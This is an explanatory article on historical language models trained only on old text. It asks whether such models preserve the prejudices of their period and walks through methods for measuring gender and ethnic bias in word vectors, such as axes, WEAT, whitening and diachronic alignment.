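# Do language models trained on historical text preserve the prejudices of their period? Measuring and mapping bias in word vectors

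## What is a historical language model, and what would make it faithful?

A historical language model is a language model trained from scratch only on text published before a chosen date, its cutoff. There is no settled name for these models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) calls them "vintage" language models, a term borrowed from the AI researcher Owain Evans, while *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) calls them History LLMs, where LLM is short for large language model. Historians, economists and psychologists want such models for much the same reason. A model trained on nothing published after 1913 has no knowledge of the First World War to suppress.

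These models also write things about women, race and empire that few publishers would now print, and some of their makers count that as a merit. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, write that their model of 1800–1875 text "preserves historical prejudices regarding empire and gender", and they call this archival honesty. "Preserves" implies that a prejudice of a certain kind and strength existed in the past, and that the model reproduces it at about the same strength. Checking that requires measuring both, and the past prejudice is hard to measure because we can't survey people from 1875. Only a minority of them left writing behind, and libraries kept only some of it. It is also unclear whether to measure the prejudice in people's heads, in the period's books, or in the particular files used for training.

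### How a prejudice gets into a model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, a second program feeds it text, compares its probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After billions of tokens, the model can continue a passage in the style of its training text. At this stage it is called a base model, and it needs further training on requests and replies, called instruction tuning, before it will reliably answer a question instead of just continuing the text.

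A historical language model can learn a prejudice from its training text without anyone writing it in as a rule. Suppose that in the training books "the Irish labourer is" comes before "idle" four times as often as before "industrious". Training reduces the model's errors by pushing it towards the same four-to-one preference. There is therefore good reason to expect prejudice to carry over, but less reason to expect it to be as strong in the model as in the books, because a model with far fewer parameters than its corpus has words cannot store every phrase and has to fill in from similar ones.

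The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its word vector or embedding. In the largest of the Polish models from *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), which were trained on print from 1800 to 1918, each list has 1,152 entries. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar lists, so a researcher can treat the lists as positions in a space and measure whether "woman" lies nearer to "nurse" or to "judge".

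Older tools produce static vectors, one per word for a whole corpus. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used vectors from successive periods to track attitudes to women and ethnic minorities. The drawback is that a static vector for "race" mixes horse races with ethnic groups. Current language models produce contextual vectors. The vector for "race" starts out the same everywhere, and each layer of the model then alters it according to the surrounding words (in a model that writes from left to right, the words before it). Göttlich and colleagues mention work by Chen, Duffy and Weigand that uses contextual vectors to separate biological, analytical and social meanings of "race" in British scientific writing. But a contextual model has no single vector for a word. Anyone who reports one has chosen a sentence and a layer, and that choice can change the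 result.

### Three ways to get a voice from the past

The easiest way to produce text in the style of a period is to prompt a modern model. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a paragraph from a book first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. People are poor at dating short passages, so a second model, trained on American English from 1810 to 2009, estimated the date of the result. The usual objection to prompting is that modern models "cannot forget", as Göttlich and colleagues put it. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) add that telling a model to ignore later knowledge is most likely to fail when that knowledge is connected to the question only through cause and effect. When the subject is prejudice, the model may also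 reproduce modern ideas of how Victorian bigots thought.

A second way is continued pretraining, in which researchers take a modern model and train it further on old text. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues, in *Time Machine GPT*, describe this as the conventional method of adapting a model to a period. It changes the model's parameters, but text from the modern web has already shaped them. Training from scratch on old text avoids that influence, but leaves researchers with much less text to train on.

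*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions built from English-language texts of 1831–1930. In one task, a model fills a gap in a period passage and is scored on whether it gives the true wording a higher probability than the decoys. The base version of talkie, a model trained from scratch on text from before 1931, got 39.5% of these right. Qwen 2.5 7B, a modern model about half its size, got 8.6% without fine-tuning and 36.2% with it, which closed most of the gap. Fine-tuning helped less on questions about longer answers written for a specified social setting, where talkie got 24.9%, the tuned Qwen 14.9% and the untuned one 9.5%. When models had to write freely, commercial ones did better than any historical model. These scores don't measure prejudice, but they suggest that the case for training from scratch rests mainly on keeping later text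 out of the model, and less on producing a more convincing period voice.

### The main models

Most of the figures in the table come from the models' builders. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's own model, TypewriterLM, and also gives sizes for GPT-1900 and Mr. Chatterbox. The amount of text behind GPT-1900 comes from the page for one of its chat versions, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*. Luo and colleagues also report the 80 billion tokens for Ranke-4B, the Zurich family of models by Göttlich, Loibner, Jiang and Voth. *History-LLMs Project*, a project summary posted by iamwil, lists the family's five cutoffs and reports that its text came from a dated collection of 600 billion tokens.

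| Model | Parameters | Period or cutoff | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 1800–1875 | 16.06 billion words, mostly British; training stopped after about 13 billion tokens | Grigorian and Yaghoobian |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1837–1899 | Victorian British texts | Luo and colleagues |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | before 1900 | 22 billion tokens | Luo and colleagues; *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* |
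| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1700–1913 | 54 billion tokens | Luo and colleagues |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 1800–1918 | 3.1 billion words of Polish (6.7 billion tokens) | Kocur |
| talkie | 13 billion | end of 1930 | 260 billion tokens | Levine and colleagues |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939, 1946 | 80 billion tokens | Luo and colleagues; iamwil |

Token counts are only roughly comparable, because each project splits words into tokens differently. Kocur calculates that the Polish corpus would shrink from 6.75 to 5.36 billion tokens with a larger vocabulary of word pieces. A model's training data may also include text from after its intended cutoff. According to the page for a stricter version of GPT-1900, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base "includes some post-1900 data".

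### From what people believed to what the chatbot writes

Between a Victorian's opinion and a chatbot's sentence lie several steps, and each of them can change how much prejudice comes through:

beliefs → print → what libraries kept and scanned → cleaned corpus → base model → tuned chatbot

The first loss is the largest and the hardest to measure. Michael Varnum, a psychologist who hopes to use such models to study past minds, told Scientific American that for most of history few people could write, and fewer still wrote anything that survives, so the data lean towards the elite and the educated. The TimeCapsule corpus has 218 million masculine pronouns and 43.7 million feminine ones, about five to one. Grigorian and Yaghoobian read this as a record of male dominance in Victorian print. It may be, but the ratio reflects their mix of documents at least as much as the period. Parliamentary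 and legal papers make up 37% of the documents and literary fiction under 7%, and a different mix from the same decades could well give a different ratio.

Libraries make the next selection, since a corpus samples only what institutions chose to scan, which is narrower than what was printed. Kocur is unusually open about this. By size, 78.6% of the Polish corpus comes from one digital library, the Jagiellonian in Kraków. The Polish National Library's collection, which Kocur rates best for the period press, is missing because its server blocked access to the text in the summer of 2026. Of the scanned documents, 62% were published in Austria-Hungary and 22.8% in the Russian Empire. If Warsaw papers were either more or less hostile to Jews than Kraków papers, the corpus misstates the Polish average, and the error can't be detected from the corpus alone. TypewriterLM also depends on one library,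 with 97.7% of its text coming from Harvard's digitised books.

Cleaning then removes some of the remaining text. Kocur's filters cut about 16% of the scanned text by size, mostly lines with too few alphabetic words. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts page scans to text, does subtler damage. Kocur tried to correct twenty sample passages by hand and gave up on nine, typically because the software had interleaved two newspaper columns line by line. This affects word vectors because they depend on which words appear near each other, and interleaving puts words from unrelated articles together.

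Training compresses the cleaned corpus into a model, and Underwood and colleagues warn that this may flatten the differences between documents. If a loud minority in the corpus is viciously hostile and the rest are indifferent, training could produce a model that reflects mild hostility throughout, which would match the average but misrepresent the period.

Finally, faithfulness depends on the tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot. The makers of *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* tuned it on 32,489 conversation pairs from which they had removed strong opinions, political positions and "period-inappropriate moral judgments". A low prejudice score for that chatbot would be weak evidence about the nineteenth century. Milder tuning also matters. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that when 100 instances of talkie's chat version were asked what year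 it was, the median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the model's cutoff. When asked about themselves, 70 instances gave overwhelmingly male personas, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman. The essay attributes the chatbot's late-Victorian manner partly to the etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides in its tuning data.

### Faithful to what?

A model can therefore be faithful to at least three things. It is faithful to its corpus if the prejudices measured in the model match those measured in the training text. It is faithful to the period's print if its prejudices match those in everything published at the time, including texts that no library kept. It is faithful to the population's beliefs if its prejudices match what people thought, including people who never wrote anything.

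Writers on these models differ in which of the three they mean. Levine and colleagues keep to the first when they warn that talkie "reflects the culture and values of the texts it was trained on". Varnum and colleagues aim at the last when they suggest that answers from simulated individuals could "in principle" reflect the psychology of past societies, including typical attitudes to gender roles (quoted in Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*). Yakura and colleagues, who ran an experiment with talkie, say that talking to such a model does not establish what the historical population believed.

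An invented example shows how far apart the targets can be. Suppose that in some country in 1870, well-off men are 5% of adults, and 80% of them believe women are unfit to practise medicine. Among all other adults, 40% believe this. The share in the whole adult population is then 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40% = 42%.

Now suppose that well-off men write 90% of the printed passages on the subject, and that authors write what they think. Then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76% of printed passages are hostile, or 7,600 out of 10,000. Libraries later scan half of the hostile passages but only a quarter of the 2,400 friendly ones, because the hostile passages tend to be in bound journals and official reports, while many of the friendly ones appeared in cheap pamphlets. That leaves 3,800 hostile and 600 friendly passages, so the corpus is 86% hostile. A base model trained on it continues a neutral opening with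 a hostile opinion 86% of the time.

This model matches its corpus to the percentage point, but it overstates hostility in print by 10 points and hostility in the population by 44. A badly trained model that scored 42% would match the population exactly, but only by luck, because it would have misrepresented its corpus.

### The same measure on both sides

Of the three targets, only the corpus can be measured in full, so a test has to begin there. The test applies the same measure of prejudice, *m*, to the training text and the model, then calculates the gap *m*(model) − *m*(corpus). The gap need not be zero, because two random halves of one corpus will also differ a little, and that difference is a fair guide to how large a gap to accept. The comparison should use the base model where possible, because a gap found in a chatbot might come from its tuning.

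A model can reproduce the prejudices of its period without being faithful to its corpus. Suppose 60% of the relevant passages in a corpus are hostile. One model trained on it writes hostile text 60% of the time, and another does so 95% of the time. Both contain period prejudice, and both may look very different from a modern model, which is the comparison Grigorian and Yaghoobian make for TimeCapsule. But only the first is faithful to the corpus, because the second exaggerates its hostility.

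Kocur uses a similar design for a different question, whether later language had got into the Polish models. It uses the same list of post-1918 vocabulary to search the corpus and to test the models, so that the two sets of numbers can be compared. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on post-1918 words than on period words, meaning that it gave them a much lower probability. The abstract also warns that the models "reproduce period prejudice, including antisemitic statements". This shows that the prejudice is there, but not whether the newspapers in the corpus contained more or less of it.

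## How is a stereotype measured from word vectors?

To compare a model with its corpus, researchers need a numerical measure of prejudice that they can compute on both. Counting how often "nurse" appears beside "woman" and how often beside "man" is misleading, because writers tend to mention only what is unusual. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse" in modern text, so a count would make nursing look like men's work. In the paper's word vectors, "nurse" was still closer to "female" than to "male". A vector reflects a word's usual surroundings, so two words can be close together without ever appearing side by side.

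### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness is the angle between two vectors, expressed as its cosine:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

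Static vectors often have about 300 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let man = (1, 0), woman = (0, 1) and nurse = (1, 3). The length of "nurse" is √(1 + 9) = 3.16. Its cosine with "woman" is 3 / 3.16 = 0.95, and with "man" it is 1 / 3.16 = 0.32. Bolukbasi and colleagues count the inequality between these two cosines as bias. They don't count the closeness of "nurse" to "woman" in itself, since nurses are people and the word should lie fairly close to both.

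### The gender axis

A semantic axis puts that inequality into one number. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives a direction, (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1), which runs from the female end to the male end. The projection of "nurse" is how far its vector reaches along this direction:

1. The dot product of nurse and axis is 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2.
2. The length of the axis is √2 = 1.41, so the projection is −2 / 1.41 = −1.41.
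3. Dividing by the length of "nurse" as well gives the cosine, −1.41 / 3.16 = −0.45.

Both numbers are negative, so "nurse" leans towards "woman". Doubling the nurse vector to (2, 6) doubles the projection to −2.83 but leaves the cosine at −0.45. The length of a word's vector depends partly on how often the word occurs and on the training settings, which have nothing to do with gender, so raw projections from different models are not comparable. "Nurse" could lean equally towards "woman" in a corpus where its projection is −1.41 and a model where it is −2.83, but someone comparing the projections might conclude that the model had doubled the stereotype.

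The remedy is to scale every vector, including the axis, to length 1 before projecting. The projection is then the same thing as the cosine, which is how Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, define their measure. They also avoid relying on one pair of seed words. Their axis is the average of several differences (man − woman, he − she, him − her and so on):

axis = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

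Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the two words of the i-th pair, and n is the number of pairs. The average over six to ten pairs matched human judgements better than any single pair did.

Those judgements came from 398 Americans, who rated 59 items such as steak, boxing and opera from 0 to 100 on scales of gender, class and race. Across four sets of modern vectors, the ratings correlated with the corresponding axis at 0.78 to 0.90 for gender and 0.40 to 0.60 for class. For race, the correlation was 0.70 in vectors trained on news and only 0.17 in vectors trained on books. The low figure for books is a concern for researchers studying historical models, because most of their available text is books. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that non-fiction and technical reports carry fewer racial associations than news. They had also converted the book text to lower case, which cut their racial seed pairs from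 six to four.

### Which words stand for women?

The seed words used to define an axis affect what it measures. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed lists from 18 widely cited papers and found some odd choices. One list for "unpleasant" contained "cancer", "jail" and "poverty", which may be discussed more often in connection with some groups than others. A list for domestic work contained "mom", so any test of whether housework is linked to women would partly measure the link between "mom" and women, which is part of the word's definition.

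In one study, researchers measured how close each of six published lists of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words in two collections of book reviews. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romances but widely different results for reviews of history and biography, so the conclusion about which genre portrays women more negatively depended on which list a researcher used. One list had words like "woman" and "she", while another included "nanny" and "socialite", which are already stereotypes.

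Some methods depend on how the words are paired. Bolukbasi and colleagues find their gender direction by principal component analysis, which looks for the direction that accounts for most of the variation among the pair differences. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, so that "he" might be matched with "mother", no single direction stood out. For words of social class, the shuffled pairs gave a stronger direction than the intended ones. Kozlowski's simple average does not depend on the pairing, because the differences add up to the same total however the words are paired, but it still depends on which words are on the list.

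A sensible check is to repeat the measurement with several independently chosen word lists, and again with each seed word left out in turn. If removing one word changes the sign of the score, the result depends on that word. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) uses a more systematic check on a Japanese corpus. For each year, a program redraws the lists of gender words and topic words at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. The spread of the scores indicates how much the result depends on the choice of words, though only among those in the original lists.

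Even well-chosen seeds can pick up something besides the intended idea. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, measured the gender leaning of up to about 100,000 English words and phrases in each of 12 language models and compared it with people's ratings of how concrete each one is. In all 12, masculine terms tended to be more abstract. On a five-point concreteness scale, the most feminine tenth of terms averaged 3.42 and the most masculine tenth averaged 2.83. The relation is weak (an average correlation of −0.17), but it could distort a comparison of "legislation" with "kitchen". Some of the difference in their gender leaning may come from how abstract the words are rather than from any view of women in politics. Comparing words of similar concreteness, such as "parliament" and "kitchen", would help.

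### When the axis shows nothing

A score near zero on the gender axis is weak evidence that a stereotype is absent. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed "debiasing" vectors by deleting the gender direction from every word that isn't gendered by definition, which leaves "nurse" no closer to "she" than to "he". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the old stereotypes could still be recovered from vectors treated this way.

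"Lipstick on a Pig" tested word vectors that had been treated to remove gender bias. It took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words, judged by the original vectors, and had a program sort their treated vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original leanings with 92.5% accuracy, down from 99.9% before treatment. A second experiment trained a classifier on 1,000 such words to predict their original leaning and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right for 88.88% of them, down from 98.25% before treatment. "Nurse" had moved away from "she" but was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which had moved away too.

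Nobody is likely to debias a historical model this way, but the finding matters for the test of fidelity because a model and its corpus could place words similarly along the axis and still group them differently. Gonen and Goldberg offer a second measure, the share of a word's nearest neighbours that lean male or female, which would detect this difference. In the debiased vectors, this share still had a correlation of 0.69 with the original bias. Using this measure requires a set of untreated vectors to define which neighbours count as male or female, and in a historical comparison the corpus vectors could serve as that set.

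### An axis for empire

A historian of empire might want an axis from "savage" to "civilised", to see where "Irish", "Zulu" and "Bengali" fall on it. Using the same arithmetic, the historian would subtract the vector for "savage" from that for "civilised", "barbarous" from "cultivated" and "primitive" from "enlightened", then average the three differences and scale the result to length 1. Each people's score is the cosine between this axis and the vector for its name. A negative score would mean that the name falls towards the "savage" end.

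Seed words for savagery and civilisation are much harder to choose than those for gender. "He" and "she" have the same grammatical role and differ in little except gender, while "savage" and "civilised" differ in several ways. "Savage" is a noun as well as an adjective, describes dogs, attacks and book reviews, and is an insult that suggests violence. The name of a people might therefore score as "savage" because newspapers covered a war in their country, or because journalists disliked the place for reasons unrelated to any ranking of peoples by how civilised they were supposed to be. Adding "heathen" to the list brings in religion, which was part of the ideology for some writers but not for others.

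Researchers can investigate what such an axis measures by looking for other axes that lie close to it. Kozlowski and colleagues compare an axis of interest with 1,775 pairs of opposites from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of word relations, to see which run most nearly parallel to it. If "good–bad" is the nearest match for the empire axis, the axis is mostly measuring approval. A researcher can then subtract the part that points along good–bad and measure again, but this will also remove some of the imperial prejudice, because contempt was a large part of it. Researchers can also test the axis on the French and the Prussians in a period when they were at war. If they move towards "savage" as well, the axis is measuring violence.

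The gender axis is easier to check than the empire axis. Kozlowski and colleagues tested theirs on American books from every decade of the twentieth century by checking whether it correctly sorted popular first names into male and female, and accuracy stayed high in all ten decades. There is no comparable set of correct answers for how "civilised" Victorians thought the Bengalis were, so the main check on the empire axis is to read a sample of the passages.

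### The Word Embedding Association Test

An axis scores one word at a time. To test a whole stereotype, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair, say, flowers with pleasant words, but it uses cosines in place of reaction times. WEAT needs two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B.

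1. For each target word w, take its average cosine with the words in A and subtract its average cosine with the words in B. This is the word's leaning, s(w).
2. Add up the leanings in X and subtract the sum of the leanings in Y. This is the test statistic, S.
3. For the effect size, d, take the average leaning in X minus the average leaning in Y, and divide by the standard deviation of the leanings of all the target words together.
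4. For the permutation test, pool the target words, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculate S each time. The p-value is the share of splits that score at least as high as the original.

In the toy space, let A be "woman" and B be "man", let X be nurse = (1, 3) and governess = (1, 2), and let Y be judge = (3, 1) and soldier = (2, 1). The leanings are 0.63, 0.45, −0.63 and −0.45. The averages are 0.54 for X and −0.54 for Y, and the standard deviation is 0.55, so d = 1.08 / 0.55 = 1.97. There are only six ways to split the four words evenly between X and Y, and only the original split scores this high, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Even a perfect separation of four words is therefore poor evidence, but eight words in each set allow 12,870 splits, so the p-value can be much smaller.

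In vectors trained on 840 billion tokens from the web, Caliskan and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 for the association of flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and 1.81 for male names with career and female names with family. The conventional threshold for a "large" effect is 0.8, but it comes from experiments on people, and they stress that the subjects here are words. A small p-value means that the two word lists differ by more than a random split of the same words would. It does not indicate how many people held the stereotype.

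The effect size has a more serious drawback for comparing a model with its corpus. Because step 3 divides by the spread of the leanings, d has a ceiling of 2 and measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how large the difference is. If every leaning in the example were a tenth as large in a model, the difference between the averages would fall from 1.08 to 0.11, but d would still be 1.97. A model could lose most of its corpus's prejudice and get the same score, so tests of fidelity that use WEAT should also report the undivided difference. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution about WEAT for another reason, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that it systematically overestimates bias.

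The undivided difference has its own problem, which is that cosines from two models may be on different scales. Cosine works best when vectors spread out about evenly in all directions, and many models' vectors crowd into a narrow cone. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found that randomly chosen vectors from GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, had an average cosine of 0.997, leaving almost no room for differences. For an older set of static vectors the average was 0.19. Their remedy is called whitening. It subtracts the average vector from every word, then stretches the directions in which the vectors vary little and compresses those in which they vary a lot:

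z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries vary together. Ono and colleagues ran ten standard WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening. Whitening changed whether the result was statistically significant in more than 30% of the 70 cases, and it increased some effect sizes and decreased others. When comparing vectors from a small static model with vectors from a large language model, it seems sensible to whiten both sets in the same way, using reference sentences from the period. Whitening may also magnify directions that contain mostly noise, so the results without it are worth reporting too.

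Caliskan and colleagues began with flowers and insects because nobody disputes that people find flowers more pleasant. The same check is worth running on historical text. If vectors trained on a badly scanned corpus don't place flowers closer than insects to pleasant words, then finding no hostility to the Irish in those vectors is very weak evidence that the text contained none.

### Relative distance

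The study of changing American attitudes in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* uses straight-line distance where WEAT uses angles. Every vector first gets length 1. Averaging the vectors of all the words for one group gives v₁, and averaging those for the other group gives v₂. The score for a list of neutral words, such as occupations, is:

relative distance = Σ ( |m − v₁| − |m − v₂| )

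The sum runs over each neutral word m. A positive score means the words lie closer to the second group. Scaled to length 1, "nurse" becomes (0.32, 0.95), which is 1.17 from "man" and 0.32 from "woman". If men are the first group, the score is 1.17 − 0.32 = 0.85. A lean towards women is positive here but was negative on the man-minus-woman axis, so the sign is easy to misread when comparing papers. The sum also grows with the length of the list, so lists of different lengths should be compared by their averages.

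For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so distance and cosine should rank words in nearly the same order. This held in eight comparisons, where the correlation between the distance and cosine versions of the measure was always at least 0.97. The choice of words therefore matters far more than whether the measure uses distance or cosine.

The same study represents each ethnic group by 20 surnames. It leaves out Black Americans because its procedure produced almost identical lists for White and Black Americans, a problem no formula can fix. Antoniak and Mimno tested published surname lists for the two groups and found that an axis built from them barely separated the lists, scoring 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A null result from such lists would reflect the overlap in American surnames rather than an absence of bias.

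### Rare words and repeated runs

TimeCapsule's lopsided pronoun counts are possible evidence, but they also create a measurement problem. Antoniak and Mimno cite a finding by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT needs paired seeds of similar frequency, and that a researcher could pick seeds to produce a desired result. In a corpus where "he" is far more common than "she", an apparent gender axis may partly reflect word frequency. Researchers can choose pairs with similar counts, or randomly delete occurrences of the more common word until the counts match and then retrain the vectors. Guilbeault and Desikan controlled for frequency statistically, and for single words their correlation hardly changed (from −0.085 to −0.091). This supports their finding, but frequency could still distort results in other corpora.

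A word that occurs only a few dozen times gets an unreliable vector because its position depends on a handful of sentences, so researchers usually set a minimum number of occurrences. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* uses vectors trained only on words that occur at least 500 times. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names that were too rare in their corpus, and removed as many European American names to keep the sets equal. In studies of colonial history, a minimum first excludes the peoples that British writers mentioned least or whose names they spelled in several different ways.

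Training adds some randomness, so two runs on identical text give a word somewhat different neighbours. A common way to compare the runs is to list the word's 20 nearest neighbours in each and divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in both lists. Two lists that share 15 words contain 25 distinct words, so they score 0.6. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) applies this test to vectors trained on historical Caribbean newspapers. Breaking words into frequent fragments made the neighbours more stable between runs, but the vectors then lost the meaning of misspelt words, which are common in text full of scanning errors.

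To measure the uncertainty that comes from the texts, Kozlowski and colleagues recommend the bootstrap. Researchers draw documents at random from the corpus, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as big as the original, then train new vectors on it and record the score. They do this 20 times and drop the highest and lowest scores, and the remaining range is roughly a 90% confidence interval. If a word depends on one peculiar book, its score will vary widely, since some samples contain the book several times and others don't contain it at all. The Japanese study measures a different uncertainty by resampling the word lists and keeping the texts fixed, and a careful study would use both methods.

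Repeating the training 20 times takes little computing for static vectors, but hardly anyone can do it for a seven-billion-parameter language model, so the model's score will usually come from a single run. The interval from the corpus vectors then has to serve as the guide to how large a gap between model and corpus could be due to chance, and it probably understates the true range.

### Comparing one decade with another

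Vectors trained separately on the 1870s and the 1900s also can't be compared directly, because only the positions of words relative to one another matter in training, and the whole space can come out turned in any direction. A quarter turn of the toy space, for example, moves "man" to (0, 1), "woman" to (−1, 0) and "nurse" to (−3, 1). The new axis is (1, 1), and its cosine with the new "nurse" is −2 / (1.41 × 3.16) = −0.45, as before. But the cosine between the old "nurse" and the new one is (1 × −3 + 3 × 1) / 10 = 0, so a researcher who compared them directly would wrongly conclude that the word's meaning had changed entirely.

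Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, deal with this by turning one decade to fit the next. Put the vectors of all the shared words for decade t into a table W(t), and do the same for the following decade. Then find the rotation R (reflections are allowed too) that brings the first table as close as possible to the second:

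R = the Q that minimises ‖Q W(t) − W(t+1)‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The condition QᵀQ = I lets Q rotate the vectors without stretching them, so every cosine within a decade stays the same. This alignment is called the orthogonal Procrustes method. After alignment, the cosine between the old and new vectors for "nurse" gives some evidence of whether the word's use has changed.

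The method assumes that most words have stayed roughly where they were. Quirks of the corpus can also look like changes in meaning. Hamilton and colleagues used word2vec, a common program for training word vectors, to list the ten words in English fiction that moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of the shifts genuine. "Romance", one of the other three, had moved because some scanned novels included advertisements from their covers.

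Many comparisons don't need alignment. A researcher can build a gender axis from 1870s vectors, apply it to 1870s vectors, and compare the resulting cosine with the one for the 1900s, because each is computed within its own space. The same is true of WEAT and relative distance. This helps when testing a model against a corpus, where a rotation may not be possible because the two sets of vectors often differ in their number of entries. Alignment is necessary for following a single word through time or applying one decade's axis to another decade's words.

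### Seed words that change meaning

Rotation can't help when the seed words have changed meaning. "Gay" moved from "cheerful" towards "homosexual" in the twentieth century, and "awful" once meant "full of awe", so a list of pleasant words written today could be a poor measure of pleasantness in a text from 1830. Changes in political words can be harder to notice. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study in which Rodman trained vectors on New York Times articles about equality and found that "social" and "equality" moved apart between 1855 and 1955. This matched the decline of "social equality" as a euphemism in talk of racial segregation. A researcher who used "equality" as a seed for liberal opinion would have been measuring something else for much of that century.

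The word "male", a standard seed, appears on one of Hamilton and colleagues' lists of the words whose vectors moved most between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judge that its meaning hadn't changed, but that its use in discussions of gender equality was relatively new. An axis that includes "male" may therefore shift because people began to argue about the sexes in new terms, even if the stereotypes didn't change.

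Common words are generally safer seeds, so "he" and "she" are preferable to "gentleman" and "lady". Hamilton and colleagues found that frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones across four languages. Researchers can check each seed by printing its nearest neighbours for each period and reading them. If the neighbours of "savage" are "tribe" and "native" in one decade and "dog" and "attack" in another, they must drop the seed or use different seeds for the two decades. Using different seeds makes the lists less uniform, but each list then represents the same idea in its own time.

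TypewriterLM learned from text of 1700–1913 in a single training run, so its starting vector for "awful" blends two centuries of use. The matching corpus measurement uses word vectors trained on all of that text together, weighted as it was in training. If we compared the model with vectors from the 1900s alone, we couldn't tell whether a difference came from something it failed to learn or from something it learned from eighteenth-century text.

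## What do word vectors from different decades show about women and ethnic groups?

The usual evidence that word vectors can follow a stereotype through time comes from three studies of English-language text, mostly books. The studies aren't independent, because all three take their vectors from HistWords, a public collection that Hamilton and colleagues trained separately on each decade's text. Any agreement among them could therefore come from a shared quirk of the training. One study uses the American set. The other two use the set based on English-language Google Books, so any disagreement between those two must come from what the researchers chose to measure.

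### Occupations and the census

The earliest of the three, *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, by Nikhil Garg, Londa Schiebinger and colleagues, covers the 1910s to the 1990s. They took the share of women in each occupation from the US census. For each decade, they used relative distance to score whether words such as "nurse" and "carpenter" lay nearer to female or to male words. They then fitted a straight line between the scores and the census figures and measured the fit with r², the share of variation that the line accounts for, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one).

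The table lists their main checks, including those that used surveys.

| Vectors | Compared with | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Google News (modern) | women's share of 66 occupations, 2015 | 0.499 |
| Web pages | the same | 0.149 |
| Wikipedia and newswire | the same | 0.105 |
| Each decade, 1910s–1990s | women's share of occupations in that decade | 0.123–0.287 |
| Google News | Hispanic share of 64 occupations, 2010 | 0.279 |
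| Google News | Asian share of 64 occupations, 2010 | 0.065 |
| Google News | online workers' ratings of 44 occupations as male or female | 0.655 |
| 1970s and 1990s | people's ratings of 230 adjectives as male or female | 0.062–0.095 |
| 1930s, 1950s and 1960s | Princeton students' stereotypes of Chinese people | 0.146 |
| Change from 1930s to 1960s | change in the same stereotypes (12 adjectives) | 0.472 |

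The fits for single decades are loose but too good to be chance, and the relationship is similar across decades. A single line fitted to all nine decades has an r² of 0.236, and giving each decade its own baseline raises this only to 0.298. A given score therefore corresponds to roughly the same share of women in the 1920s as in the 1980s. The average score also moved towards women between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of these occupations grew.

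A score of zero doesn't mean equality, though. In all nine decades, the fitted line would place an occupation with no men in it slightly nearer to "he" than to "she". A researcher who took the scores at face value would conclude that nearly all work was men's work. Changes and differences in the score are much more informative than its absolute level.

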